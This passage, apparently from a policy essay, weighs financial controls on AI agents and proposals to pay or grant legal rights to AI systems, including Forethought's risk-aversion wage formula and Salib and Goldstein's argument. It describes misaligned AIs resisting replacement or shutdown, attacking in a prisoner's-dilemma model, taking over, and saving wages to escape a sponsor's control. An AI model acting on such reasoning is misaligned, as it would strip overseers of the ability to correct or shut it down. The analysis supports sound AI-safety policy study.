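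James Broughel's reply largely defends enforcement through banks. The approach has a bad reputation in the United States because of Operation Choke Point, which ran from 2013 to 2017. In that program, the Justice Department pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel objects to the choice of targets rather than the method. He would accept such controls if a law set them openly and aimed them at conduct that nobody defends. He writes that an intermediary may be the only party the law can reach when an agent has no owner to fine.

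Broughel also suggests a small fee on each agent transaction, which compute sellers and payment companies would collect. He compares it with a penny charge on email, which would ruin a spammer and barely affect anyone else. But the fee could hurt honest agents that make many small transactions. At one cent per model call, the agent in the earlier example would pay $2 a day for its 200 calls, which would raise its costs by an eighth. If it was barely breaking even, it would lose money.

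Broughel responds to concerns about evasion by arguing that every regulation misses some offenders, and that banks' identity checks sometimes fail too. He would judge a system by whether it improves behavior at the margin. That standard is harder to accept if a few agents can cause most of the harm, as Qu and colleagues fear, and Cowen and Pearson do too. Broughel also concludes that such policies would mostly fail to reach fully untethered agents.

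### The case for letting AI systems have money

All these controls rest on the assumption that people are safer if an AI system depends on them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) dispute this for future systems that outperform people at most valuable work and have goals that partly conflict with their owners'.

An owner would want to replace an AI that shares only 40 percent of the owner's goals, since one that shares 80 percent is worth much more. The AI would expect this and have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

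One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the victims of a breach would not be left to sue. But small trades could make peace more valuable than conflict. For example, an AI might trade a medical discovery for compute.

This works only while people have something the AI needs. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose main goal is to discover prime numbers and which is better than people at every task. If it is short of chips, it may still pay people to maintain its servers, because any computing it uses for maintenance can't be used to find primes. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for something they need to live, and Salib and Goldstein accept that peace through trade could then break down.

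Others propose paying AI systems without changing the law. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, proposes paying misaligned systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. Systems powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, according to the paper.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works out what such a deal might cost. Its authors suggest training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that they prefer a likely small payment to a gamble on taking over. In their model, *p* is the chance the AI gives a rebellion of succeeding, *q* is the chance it gives people of keeping their promise to pay, and *a* measures how strongly it dislikes risk. A failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. The AI cooperates if the payment is worth more than

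ln(*q* / (*q* − *p*)) / *a* dollars.

With *p* at 50 percent, *q* at 51 percent and *a* at 0.01, the payment needed is about $394, which Forethought converts to a wage of around 10 cents a day. If the AI thought it 90 percent likely that it would be paid (*q*), $81 would be enough. No payment is enough unless *q* is higher than *p*, so people's reputation for keeping promises matters more than the size of the offer. If the AI's risk aversion (*a*) were 10,000 times smaller, it would need about $1,000 a day.

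One objection to the budget model is that an AI could save its wages until it no longer needed its sponsor. At the minimum wage of 10 cents a day this hardly matters, because a year's wages would run the agent in the earlier example for just over two days. But Forethought says developers could afford to pay tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, to allow for errors. At 160 times the minimum, the wage would be $16 a day, which would cover all of that agent's running costs.

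Forethought gives two reasons why wealth would not make a risk-averse AI more willing to rebel. The AI would avoid risky investments, so it could hardly grow rich. Forethought also chose a kind of risk aversion that does not weaken as wealth increases, so savings would not make the AI bolder. These reasons hold only if the training succeeds, and Forethought expects to achieve this risk aversion only approximately. Risk aversion also does not change how long the AI could keep running after people stopped paying it.

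Larger promises create larger reserves. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers a company that sets aside 10 percent of its shares for possible payments to AI systems. It roughly estimates that this might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 1 percent of its current level. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Such deals would also help a sponsor keep control, because each new deal requires the sponsor's agreement, much like a yearly appropriation.

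Some proposals for AI rights would leave a sponsor with much less power. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their models' files and of the compute they need. Such a system would pay no rent for compute, which would greatly reduce its minimum cost *m*. A court also could not take its most valuable property as a penalty. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could still shut down a dangerous AI even if it had rights. But if the AI were entitled to due process, its sponsor would presumably have to justify the shutdown, whereas a legislature can refuse to renew an appropriation without giving a reason.

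The history of public budgets gives some support to both sides. In 1690, Ettrick explained ship money by blaming Parliament for keeping Charles I short of money, which resembles Salib and Goldstein's argument. White House officials and Chinese local governments also looked for other sources of money when their sponsors gave them too little. But Charles's extra income let him rule without Parliament for eleven years, so independent income did not make him cooperate with it.

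The Commons compromised by granting some taxes for life and others for four years. A developer could similarly give an AI small payments to keep while still controlling the compute it runs on. Forethought suggests compute as one form of payment. If the developer hosts that compute, the AI could use it for its own goals but would still depend on the developer to keep it running.
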